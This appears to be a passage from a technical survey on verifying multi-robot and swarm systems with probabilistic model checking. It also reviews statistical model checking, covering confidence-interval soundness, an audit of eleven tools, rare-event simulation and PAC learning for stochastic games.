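When robots influence each other, small deviations can build up. Suppose a swarm has to agree on one of two nest sites, and in each step a random robot adopts the opinion of another random robot. At any split, a change in one direction is as likely as a change in the other, so the mean-field equations predict that an evenly split swarm stays evenly split. But an exact counting model, which has only 11 states for ten robots, shows that the swarm is certain to agree eventually. Starting from an even split, ten robots take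 58 steps on average, or about six per robot, while 1,000 robots take about 692,000, or nearly 700 per robot. The mean-field approximation is good for a large swarm over a short period, but it eventually becomes wrong for a swarm of any size. Error bounds for mean-field models apply to a fixed period and weaken as that period gets longer.

### Swarms of any size

Robots break down and operators add new ones, so a result for exactly 100 robots may not apply for long. Checking a few sizes doesn't prove the result for other sizes, as the biased coins in Herman's ring showed. A method that covers every size can't use even the counts.

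*Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) presents such a method for requirements with a time limit. It decides whether there is a swarm size from which the requirement always holds. In the paper's model, a robot can react to whether any robot has performed an action, but not to how many have. In a big enough swarm, at least one robot will almost certainly perform each possible action in each step. The method therefore builds a small model that tracks only the robots named in the formula and assumes that every possible action occurs in every step.

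Let y be the probability of meeting the requirement in this small model, and x the required probability. All sufficiently large swarms meet the requirement if y is greater than x and fail it if y is less than x. If the two are equal, the procedure checks the smallest possible swarm and applies the result to all sizes. Lomuscio and Pirovano state that this gives the right answer for every formula of this type.

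But the rule for ties can give the wrong answer. Suppose each robot performs action a, b or c with equal probability, and the swarm fails only if some robots perform a, others perform b and none performs c. The swarm is required to succeed with probability 1. In the small model all three actions occur, so the swarm always succeeds and there is a tie. A single robot also always succeeds, so the procedure reports that the requirement holds for every size. But two robots fail with probability 2/9, and every larger swarm has some chance of failing. Ties are likely whenever the required probability is 1.

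The test case was a set of robots that explore a grid like ants. Each robot marks its cell and then moves to the neighbouring cell with the fewest marks, choosing at random if several are equal. The grid wraps around at the edges and all robots start in the same cell. The requirement is that they visit every cell within a time limit that just allows a robot to reach the farthest one. The method gave these swarm sizes as sufficient:

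| Required probability | 3 × 3 grid, 7 steps | 5 × 5 grid, 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 183 |

For a 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that a sufficient size exists, but ran out of time before finding one.

These sizes are larger than necessary because the method requires enough robots to make it likely that every possible path is followed, when the robots only have to visit every cell. On the 3 × 3 grid, a robot has four choices for its first move and then two unvisited cells to choose from, which makes eight equally likely paths. Fifteen robots cover all eight paths with probability 0.248 and sixteen with probability 0.307, so the method gives 16 robots for a target probability of 0.25. There are eight cells besides the starting cell, and the chance that N robots miss at least one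 of them is at most 8 × 0.75ᴺ. Nine robots are therefore enough to visit every cell with probability at least 0.25, and 24 are enough for 0.99.

### Without a time limit

Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide the question for all models. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) gives a procedure that sometimes returns "fail" instead of an answer. For robots not named in the formula, the procedure records only which local states contain at least one of them. With four local states, there are 15 possible combinations, whatever the size of the swarm.

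When a robot leaves a state, this model does not determine whether others remain there, so it allows both possibilities as a nondeterministic choice. The model therefore includes everything a real swarm of any size can do, plus some behaviour that no real swarm shows, and its maximum probability is an upper bound for all sizes. If a crash must have probability at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.08, the requirement holds for all swarms, once the procedure has checked the smallest ones separately. If the bound is 0.3, the procedure returns "fail", even though the true maximum might be below 0.1.

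For a foraging swarm with two types of robot, the model had 766,977 states and took about 255 seconds to build. Each query then took about 50 milliseconds. For every swarm size, the chance of bringing home a unit of food is at most 0.25 in fewer than 4 steps, 0.75 in fewer than 8, and 0.99 in fewer than 16.

In this model only one robot acts at a time, so ten robots that each act once use ten steps. A swarm whose robots all search at once could do much better in real time. The figures are also upper limits, so they don't show that any swarm is likely to find food.

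The same caution applies to *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020), in which robots can accidentally drop their food. Lomuscio and Pirovano conclude that even faulty swarms can bring home two units of food with high probability, given enough steps. An upper bound can't establish that a probability is high, but it does prove that no swarm of any size ever succeeds if its robots always drop their food.

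In another example from the 2022 article, adding robots with sensors makes an early stop more likely. Robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be wrong by up to two units in either direction, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when their sensor reads 20 or more, and they signal to the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2, which makes its robot stop too early. With n sensors, the probability that at least one reads 20 at this position is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.2 for one sensor and 0.89 for ten. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, and the procedure also computes a bound of 1 on the probability that a robot without a sensor stops in the wrong place.

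The approach also works when some agents are opponents. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020), in *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a sender with four radio channels and any number of jammers. The sender tries to deliver three messages in 15 steps, and a message gets through with probability 0.4 on a free channel and 0.1 on a jammed one. Adding a jammer can never help the sender, because the extra jammer can always do nothing. The sender's probability of success is therefore highest with no jammers, at 0.973. Four jammers can block every channel and reduce it to 0.184, and any more make no difference.

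The tool computed both bounds in about 5 seconds, while checking the system with one sender and four jammers took about 450 seconds. This method always gives an answer for requirements with a time limit, because large systems come arbitrarily close to the lower bound, but it may run forever for requirements without one.

With all these methods, the model no longer grows with the number of robots, but the number of possible sets of occupied states doubles with each additional local state of a robot. With 30 local states, there are about a billion such sets.

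### Teams of different robots

Counting doesn't help with a team of a cleaner, a courier and an inspection robot, since each has its own abilities and position. But such robots often interact little once their tasks are assigned.

In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018) simultaneously allocate tasks to robots and plan how each robot carries them out. A planner that allocated the tasks first might give one to the nearest robot even though that robot's route is often blocked. Faruq and colleagues model each robot with its own MDP and state tasks and safety rules in a temporal logic, for example "visit rooms 2 and 5 in either order and never enter the stairwell". To keep the problem manageable, they use the tasks' independence.

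One way to use this independence is to put the robots' models in a chain. The combined model begins with robot 1, which works on some of the tasks. Between tasks, the plan can hand over to robot 2, which starts from its own position with the list of tasks still open, and so on. A state then consists of one robot's position and the list of open tasks, whereas a joint state contains all the positions. With 50 positions per robot and five tasks, there are 32 possible lists, and the sizes compare as follows:

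| Robots | States in the chain | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,800 | 4 million |
| 6 | 9,600 | 500 billion |
| 10 | 16,000 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The size of the chain is the sum of the sizes of the robots' models instead of their product. It still doubles with every additional task, so three robots with 20 tasks would need 157 million states.

A plain chain leaves out all interactions between robots. The two coin-tossing robots at the doorway crash with probability 1/11, but in a chain each passes through alone, so they never crash. A chain can't represent two robots lifting a table together. It also adds up working times, so two ten-minute jobs take twenty minutes in the chain, although the robots could do them in parallel.

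The chain can also give robots information that they wouldn't have in time. Suppose each of two robots has enough battery for one task. Robot 1 tries the urgent task and succeeds with probability 0.8. In the chain, robot 2 already has the result, so it can take over the urgent task if robot 1 failed and do the other task otherwise. If robot 2 succeeds with probability 0.9, the urgent task gets done with probability 0.98. But if both robots set out at once and robot 2 goes to the other task, the probability is only 0.8. To reach 0.98, either robot 2 has to wait or both robots have to try the urgent task and leave the other one undone.

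Handling failures therefore takes extra work. Faruq and colleagues generate a sequence of team plans and refine them so that other robots take over the tasks of a robot that fails. In a later article, *A Framework for Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning under Uncertainty*, they also plan for tasks that a robot leaves partly completed when it fails. In a doctoral thesis on the same problem, Faruq computes the expected number of tasks a team completes when its robots may fail.

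### Checking one robot under an assumption about another

Some robots affect each other at only a few points. Assume-guarantee reasoning checks each robot separately, using a stated assumption about how the others behave.

Suppose a courier robot carries fragile loads through a door that another robot operates. The assumption A is that the door never closes on the courier, and the goal G is that the load never gets damaged. A simple probabilistic rule has two premises:

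- In the door robot's model, whatever the courier does, the probability that A fails is at most 0.02.
- In the courier's model, whatever the door does, the probability that A holds and the load still gets damaged is at most 0.05.

So when the two work together, the probability of damage is at most 0.07. If the load is damaged, either A failed or the damage happened even though A held, so the two probabilities can be added. The rule doesn't require the two failures to be independent.

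If the door robot has 500 states and the courier 2,000, the joint model can have a million. The separate checks need at most 5,000 states in total, even with an extra bit in each model to record whether A has failed. But the rule gives only an upper limit on the probability of damage. If the requirement allows a probability of at most 0.06 and the rule gives a limit of 0.07, we can't tell whether the robots meet the requirement.

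The assumption has to be strong enough to ensure the courier's safety and weak enough for the door robot to satisfy. "The door never closes" would keep the courier safe, but a working door would violate it. "The door opens at least once an hour" is easy to satisfy but doesn't rule out accidents. A useful assumption may have to describe the order in which the robots signal and move, which can make it almost as complicated as the door robot.

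A program that searches for assumptions has a huge number of candidates. If an assumption is a machine with four states that reacts to five kinds of event, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to define its transitions. Counterexamples also give less guidance than in ordinary model checking, where a single bad run shows what is wrong with an assumption. In the probabilistic case, a counterexample is usually a set of runs whose total probability is too high. Parker describes progress on both counter abstraction and assume-guarantee methods in probabilistic model checking as limited.

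### Use on physical robots

All of the swarm results above concern models. Konur and colleagues based their model of a foraging robot on earlier robotics research but left out how robots avoid each other, and crowding is one of the main reasons a larger swarm can perform worse than a smaller one.

Probabilistic model checking has had more practical use in planning. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe STRANDS, a long-term project that used mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots' control software reran model checking on MDPs as the map of their surroundings changed, and balanced several objectives. In another project, a planner for autonomous underwater vehicles used model checking to decide how to collect data from sensors in the water. In a real-world trial, its plans did better than existing hand-designed ones.

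Both projects show that model checking can run as part of a working robot's software. They are weaker evidence for this section's methods because, although STRANDS used several robots, the survey mentions no joint model of a team in either project and no guarantee about how several robots behave together.

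## How many simulations a guarantee needs: an audit of the tools

Counting robots, or analysing them one at a time, makes the joint model smaller. Statistical model checking needs no joint model, but it does need a reliable rule for turning the outcomes of simulated runs into a claim about the model. Researchers checked the rules in eleven tools and found that nine tools used at least one rule that can fail more often than stated or that nobody has proved correct.

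In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons set out the method, using simulated runs to infer whether the probability that a system meets a requirement is above a given threshold. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004), Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues used such runs to estimate the probability itself.

### From a count to an interval

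Let p be the true probability of a crash and p̂ the share of k simulated runs that crash. To bound the gap between them, let X = 1 if a run crashes and X = 0 otherwise. The difference X − p has mean zero and lies in a range of length 1, so the mean of e^(t(X − p)) is at most e^(t²/8) for every positive t. For k independent runs these means multiply, so the product of the k factors has a mean of at most e^(kt²/8).

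If p̂ is too high by ε or more, that product is at least e^(tkε). A positive quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so this happens with probability at most e^(kt²/8 − tkε). The bound is lowest at t = 4ε, which gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²)

Okamoto proved this in 1959, and Hoeffding later extended it to other bounded quantities. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the two together have a probability of at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep this below δ, we need

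k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a confidence level of 95%, δ is 0.05. An error of at most 0.01 then takes 18,445 runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval needs fewer runs because it uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability δ/2. Its upper end is the value at which a count no higher than the observed one would have probability δ/2. For the same error and confidence level, it needs at most 9,701 runs, and that many only if about half of them crash.

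For the 931 crashes in 10,000 doorway runs, the interval from Okamoto's bound extended up to 0.1067, which is too high to confirm the requirement P≤0.1 [ F crash ]. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same runs is 0.0875 to 0.0990, so the requirement holds at the 95% confidence level.

### Testing against a threshold

We don't need to estimate the crash probability if we only want to know whether it is below 0.1. Younes and Simmons used Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide after each run whether to stop.

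The user first chooses an indifference region around the threshold, say from 0.095 to 0.105. The test then tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the crash probability is 0.105, divided by their probability if it is 0.095. The ratio starts at 1. Each crash multiplies it by 0.105/0.095, or about 1.105, and each run without a crash multiplies it by 0.895/0.905, or about 0.989. With an allowed error of 5% in each direction, the test stops when the ratio rises above 19, and the result is "above the threshold", or when it falls below 1/19, and the result is "below". These limits are approximate, so the true error can be as high as 5.3%.

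For the doorway, where the true value is 1/11, this takes about 2,900 runs on average. If the robots crashed half the time, about 70 runs would be enough. The worst case is a probability close to the threshold, which takes about 7,800 runs on average.

When the true value lies inside the indifference region, either answer counts as correct. With a region from 0.09 to 0.11, the true value of 0.0909 would have been inside it, and the user could not have learned from the test whether the requirement holds. A narrower region avoids this but takes more runs.

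### What more agents cost

Neither formula contains the number of agents or states. Each run contributes one "yes" or "no", and how much p̂ varies depends only on p and the number of runs. A system of twenty robots therefore needs no more runs than a system of two for the same error and confidence level, but each run may take longer.

Hérault and colleagues measured this on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n philosophers share n forks and each needs two to eat. They checked whether some hungry philosopher eventually eats, and compared their tool with PRISM on the same computer:

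| Philosophers | Joint states | Steps per run | Simulation, seconds | PRISM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 20 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 billion | 30 | 125 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 50 | 387 | 137 |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 55 | 531 | 2,470 |
| 30 | – | 65 | 823 | out of memory |
| 100 | – | 148 | 8,364 | out of memory |

With an error of 0.01 and δ set to 10⁻¹⁰, their formula requires 948,760 runs in every row. This is eight times Okamoto's bound, so 118,595 runs would have been enough. From 3 to 100 philosophers, the simulation time grew by a factor of 239, because runs became 7.4 times as long and each step took about 32 times as long, roughly in proportion to the number of philosophers.

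PRISM was faster up to 20 philosophers because this model is regular enough for decision diagrams. PRISM can also check the requirement that someone eats with probability 1, whereas no number of simulations can distinguish a probability of 1 from one slightly below it.

Checking some requirements still involves going through joint states, even with simulation. In *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics*, Ramesh and Rao consider requirements about what agents know, such as the probability that one person in an epidemic comes to know that at least 60% of the population is infected. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every joint state consistent with what the agent can observe. Suppose there are 20 people, each with three possible health states, and each person can observe only their own. More than a billion joint states are then consistent with what one person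 observes, and a simulator would have to go through them within a single run.

Ramesh and Rao check a random sample of these states instead, which reduced accuracy by 1–2% for most requirements in their experiments. Sampling can produce the false result that an agent knows a fact, but never the false result that it doesn't. If one state in a thousand contradicts the fact, a sample of 1,000 misses all such states with probability 0.37, and the confidence interval computed from the runs doesn't account for this error.

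### Which tools kept their promise

A statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated confidence, whatever that value is. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) collected the default methods of the eleven statistical model checkers they knew of. They relied on the papers describing the tools, and for five tools they also tested a current version or read its documentation. Their judgement of the methods builds on the comparison of intervals for probabilities in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024).

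The table gives the defaults for estimating a probability. The user either fixes the number of runs and gets a margin of error, or fixes the margin of error and the tool calculates when to stop. "Repeated" means the tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough.

| Tool | Number of runs fixed | Error fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | normal, repeated |
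| FIG | Wilson | Student's t, repeated |
| HYPEG | – | Student's t, repeated |
| MODES, older version | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeSta | – | normal, repeated |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | Student's t, repeated |
| SBIP | normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, repeated |

With a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools were sound, but three of those used Okamoto's bound, which requires more runs than necessary. With a fixed error, only two of ten tools were sound, and both used Okamoto's bound. The audit's calculations found no incorrect coverage for Chen's method, but nobody has proved the method sound.

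The normal, Student's t and Wilson intervals all rest on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The normal interval is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k) at the 95% level. The theorem describes the limit as the number of runs goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of runs. If we simulate the doorway 20 times, the probability that no run crashes is 0.15. In that case p̂ is 0 and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true value of 0.091. The interval is therefore wrong in at least 15% of analyses. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result goes from 0 to 0.168, which includes the true value.

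### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

If a program stops at the first narrow interval, its stopping point depends on chance, and an unlucky streak of runs can make the interval both narrow and wrong. Fixing the number of runs for the worst case avoids this kind of early stopping, though it can seem wasteful because early results may show that fewer runs would do.

Suppose a program simulates the doorway repeatedly, computes the normal interval after each run from the 50th on, and stops once the error is at most 0.05. If the first 50 runs contain at most one crash, it stops immediately with an interval that ends at 0.059 or lower. If they contain two crashes and the next five runs contain none, it stops after 55 runs with an interval that ends at 0.086. All of these intervals lie below the true value, and together these cases have a probability of 11.6%. Intervals that lie above the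 true value add to the miss rate. With the number of runs fixed at 127, which gives the same error on typical results, the normal interval would miss the true value 6.2% of the time, so most of the excess comes from the stopping rule.

This problem remains even with a sound interval. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of the repeated Clopper-Pearson method at a nominal 90% and found that it fell below 90% for some values of p.

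A two-stage procedure can safely reduce the number of runs. In the doorway example, we could first simulate 1,000 runs and compute a 99% interval for the crash probability, whose upper end would typically be near 0.117. We would then plan the second stage for a crash probability of 0.117 instead of 0.5 and analyse it at the 96% level. The chances of error in the two stages, 1% and 4%, add up to the permitted 5%. Estimating the crash probability to within 0.01 takes about 5,500 runs over the two stages, compared with 9,701 in a single stage.

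Another solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each number of runs. With probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true value, so a program can stop after any number of runs and keep the guarantee. A crude version uses Okamoto's bound and gives the n-th interval an error probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)), which adds up to 0.05 over all n. After 10,000 runs its margin of error is 0.033, compared with 0.014 for a single interval planned in advance. Statisticians have found tighter versions, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to model checking.

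### Rewards that are rare and large

The largest failure that Budde and colleagues report concerns an expected reward. In their example, a run earns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise earns nothing, so the expected reward is 1. They simulated 500 runs at a time and computed nominal 95% intervals from the normal distribution. Only about 39% of these intervals contained the true value, because with probability 0.61 all 500 runs earn nothing and the interval contains only 0.

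On more typical models, the normal interval misses the true value only modestly more often than it should when the number of runs is fixed, but stopping early can make it miss much more often. For each of 44 test cases from a standard collection, the team repeated a 1,000-run analysis 5,000 times. The interval contained the true value 94.6% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case, and its coverage was significantly below 95% in ten cases. When the program recomputed the interval after every run so that it could stop early, coverage was significantly too low in 16 cases and fell to 72.3% in the worst.

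Sound intervals exist if the reward of a run has a known upper limit, but they can be very wide. In one test case, a collector draws four coupons at a time until all 15 kinds have turned up, which takes 12.8 draws on average. With a limit of 850 steps, the reward of a run could in principle be as high as 851. After 1,000 runs, the normal interval had an error of 0.28, compared with 36.5 for Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for results anywhere in the permitted range.

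The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, halves that to about 18.7. It bounds the whole distribution instead of the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of simulated runs with a result of at most x is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) of the true probability, for every x at once. The lowest and highest averages that fit within this band then bound the expected reward.

Without a step limit, a run that passes through a rewarding loop can earn any amount. Sampling alone then gives no upper bound on the mean, because it cannot rule out an extremely rare run with an extremely large reward. It does give a lower bound, because no run earns less than zero. The program computes this bound by replacing the largest results with 0 and taking the average. With 10,000 runs at the 95% confidence level, it replaces the top 1.4%. For the coupon collector, the lower bounds were 9.9 after 100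 runs, 11.8 after 1,000 and 12.4 after 10,000.

For a model with finitely many states, an upper limit is possible in theory, because long runs become increasingly unlikely. But the calculation has to assume the slowest model that fits the known facts. For a five-state chain with no transition probability below 0.05 and a reward of at most 1 per step, Budde and colleagues' formula requires more than 100 million rounds of five steps.

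Quantiles avoid the problem because a few enormous results hardly affect them. The 0.3-quantile is the smallest value that a run stays at or below with probability at least 0.3. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 simulations of a coupon collector model with 17 billion states. Using DKW, they showed that the 0.3-quantile is 10 or 11 draws, but the same runs gave no upper limit on the mean.

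### What has changed since

MODES, where the team implemented its recommendations, now has sound defaults. Its designers first switched to the Wilson interval with a correction, whose coverage can still fall slightly below the stated level when that level is high, and then to the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the user sets the allowed error, MODES calculates the number of runs in advance. For expected rewards, it uses the DKW and Hoeffding inequalities.

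PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* gives the Student's t interval as the default for estimating a probability, as in the audit. Users can get a sound result by choosing a method based on Okamoto's bound instead.

Newer tools differ in the intervals they use. *SENTIL* (2026) offers both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval. In tests with 10,000 repetitions of 100 runs each, Clopper-Pearson coverage was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points above the nominal level. *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, has a proof that uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, but the tool uses the Wilson interval on the grounds that its coverage is similar. The coverage is similar for most failure rates but not for low ones. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 600 and we run 100 trials, the 95% Wilson interval misses that rate whenever at least one failure occurs, which happens 15% of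 the time.

The early-stopping problem also persists. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), which studies information leaks in processors, describes a loop that adds runs and recalculates a Clopper-Pearson confidence level until it reaches the target. The paper states that the result then has at least that confidence level. But the guarantee for a fixed number of runs doesn't apply here, because each recalculation is another chance to stop on an unlucky streak.

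### When the guarantee applies

Even a sound formula gives a guarantee only under certain conditions:

- **The runs are independent.** If 20 computers each simulate 500 runs from the same random seed, the 10,000 results contain only 500 different runs. The error by Okamoto's bound is then 0.061, although the formula for 10,000 runs gives 0.014.
- **The simulator follows the model.** If a bug lets robot B see robot A's coin before tossing its own, more runs give a more precise answer about the wrong system.
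- **No choices are left open.** If an MDP leaves choices open, PRISM resolves them uniformly at random, like the coin-tossing robots, and displays a warning.
- **The program can tell when a run is over.** It must know that nothing later in the run could change the "yes" or "no".

The number of runs needed also depends on how many requirements we check. If we check 20 requirements at the 95% level, up to one interval will be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all 20 intervals are correct, we can divide δ by 20, which raises the number of runs Okamoto's bound requires from 18,445 to about 33,400. We can use the same runs for all 20 requirements.

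The condition on ending runs is easy to meet if the requirement has a time limit, and Younes and Simmons allowed only such requirements. Without a limit, a run with no crash so far is over only when it enters a crash-free group of states that it can never leave. A run inside such a group looks the same as a run inside a group that is merely hard to leave. For example, a robot that has circled for 1,000 steps may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of breaking out and crashing.

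Given the smallest transition probability in the model, a program can calculate how long a simulation must stay within a group of states before concluding that it cannot leave. But the program has to store the states it has visited, which may be all of them, so it loses the memory advantage of simulation. It also has to reserve part of δ for wrong conclusions. Budde and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every such group is a single state, which is true of most standard test models.

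PRISM cuts off runs at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any of them is still undecided. If each robot at the doorway tries with probability 0.0001 per step, about 13.5% of runs are longer than that. The user can raise the limit, but discarding the unfinished runs is generally a mistake. If crashes come from slow wear, for example, the discarded runs are the ones most likely to crash. Counting unfinished runs as safe is better, because this gives a valid estimate of the probability of a crash within 10,000 steps, which is a lower bound on the probability of a crash at any time.

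### Failures too rare to see

Safety requirements often concern failures with a probability of one in a million or less. If a run fails with probability p, then k runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁶, k must be large enough that this probability is at most 0.05 when p = 10⁻⁶. That takes ln(20)/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million, runs without a failure. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing controllers, relies on a guarantee of this type: if the search finds no counterexample, the probability of one is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

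Adding more runs after one of the 3 million fails weakens the guarantee. A plan that allows one failure needs 4.74 million runs, but switching to it only after the first plan fails gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure probability of exactly one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Measuring such a probability takes far more runs than bounding it. Estimating it to within 10% of its true value would require about 384 million runs, and a failure ten times as rare would require ten times as many. At the speed of Hérault and colleagues' simulation of 100 philosophers, 3 million runs would take about seven hours and 384 million about 39 days. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that exhaustive checking avoids this difficulty because it accounts for rare paths as well as common ones. But it needs an error bound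 well below the probability in question and a model small enough to explore.

Importance sampling makes the failure more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a robot fails only if three independent faults occur in the same run, each with probability 0.01, so the failure probability is one in a million. We simulate a version in which each fault has probability 1/2. One run in eight then fails, and we count each failure as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 instead of 1. The average is again one in a million. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is 2.6% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion runs to achieve the same error.

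In the ideal version, every run fails and carries the same weight, so the estimate has no random error. Here this means setting all three fault probabilities to 1. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) explains that this ideal usually cannot be achieved, because adjusting the model's parameters may not produce it and finding it typically requires going through all the transitions, which simulation is meant to avoid.

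A poor choice of sampling probabilities can make the estimate badly wrong. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) gives two conditions for a good choice: failures must be frequent in the simulation, and the different ways of failing must occur in nearly the same proportions as in the original model. Suppose a software bug can also make the robot fail, with probability 0.000009, and we leave this probability unchanged because we didn't think of the bug. The true failure probability is now one in 100,000. In 91% of analyses with 10,000 runs, the bug never appears. The estimate is then close to one in a million, ten times too low, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Ordinary simulation would most likely have shown no failures, but its upper limit of 0.0003 would have been correct. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) also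 warns that importance sampling can do much worse than ordinary simulation.

Importance splitting keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and divides the path to a failure into stages. In *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards express the probability of failure as a product of conditional probabilities. Suppose a robot's battery must fall through ten levels to run empty, and has a 1/4 chance of reaching each next level before it is recharged. The chance of an empty battery is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The program simulates 1,000 runs from the start, of which about 250 reach the first level. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the states those 250 reached, and repeats this at each level. If the runs at each level behave independently, 10,000 short runs give a typical relative error of about 17%.

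The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the levels measure how close a run is to failure. Suppose that nearly all empty batteries come from a damaged charger, which affects one run in 500, and that the damage has no effect until after the first level. With probability 0.61, none of the 250 runs that reach that level has a damaged charger. All later runs are then copies of healthy ones, and the estimate is far too low. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good measure of closeness "a well-known highly non-trivial task", and derives one automatically from the structure of a fault tree, a diagram of how component faults combine into a system failure.

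The intervals reported with these estimates are usually asymptotic, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), so they share the weakness of the normal interval. Budde and colleagues left sound intervals for rare-event methods to future work. One obstacle is that the weights in importance sampling may have no useful upper bound, which creates the same problem as rare and large rewards.

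## When the probabilities are unknown and other agents can choose

The interval rules for simulation assume that the simulator follows a known model in which no agent makes choices. Often neither assumption holds, because engineers may be able to observe a system without knowing its transition probabilities, and the system may contain agents with their own goals. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first algorithm for stochastic games that handles both difficulties and provides a statistical guarantee. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the result is within a stated error of the true value, except with a stated small probability.

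### Why more runs do not find the worst strategy

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions twenty times in each run, and causes a crash only if it picks the wrong one every time. If it chooses by coin toss, about one run in a million ends in a crash, and there is a 99% chance that 10,000 simulations will show no crash. This result applies only to a robot that tosses coins, because one that picks the wrong action every time is certain to cause a crash.

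We could search for a bad strategy instead. In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) start by choosing actions at random and record, for each action in each state, the share of runs using it that ended badly. They then make the actions with the highest shares more likely and repeat. Finally, they fix the resulting strategy and estimate its probability of a bad outcome with standard statistical model checking.

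If that strategy violates the requirement, it is a counterexample, subject only to the usual statistical error. If the search finds no counterexample, the requirement may still fail. Henriques and colleagues argue that repeating the search quickly reduces the chance of missing a counterexample. Ashok and colleagues object that the method can't measure how far a strategy is from the worst one, and cite later work which found that the method does not always converge to it. In the example with twenty choices, the search has nothing to learn from until the first crash, which takes about a million runs.

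### Learning the transition probabilities

Transition probabilities do not depend on anyone's strategy. If a program learns them, value iteration can cover all strategies at once, including those that no simulation has followed. The 2019 algorithm does this for turn-based games in which one player wants to reach a goal, with no time limit, and the other wants to prevent it. It works in rounds:

1. Simulate the system 10,000 times from its initial state, and count how often each action in each state leads to each successor.
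2. Turn the counts into lower bounds. If an action led to a successor in k of n tries, the probability of that transition is at least k/n − c, where c = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), except with probability δ.
3. Run value iteration on the states seen so far, with a lower and an upper value for each state. Any probability that the bounds leave unassigned counts as 0 in the lower value and as 1 in the upper value.
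4. Stop if the two values of the initial state are close enough. Otherwise, start another round.

In the first round, the program chooses actions at random. In later rounds, the player trying to reach the goal takes the action with the highest upper value, and its opponent takes the one with the lowest lower value. These actions might still turn out to be the best, often because few runs have tried them and their upper and lower values are far apart. The program therefore uses most of its runs on actions that can still change the answer.

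In an example from the paper, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 1/2. In five tries, it leads to the goal once and to the dead end four times. With δ = 0.1, the margin c is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 tries with an even split, the probability of reaching the goal is bounded between 0.45 and 0.55.

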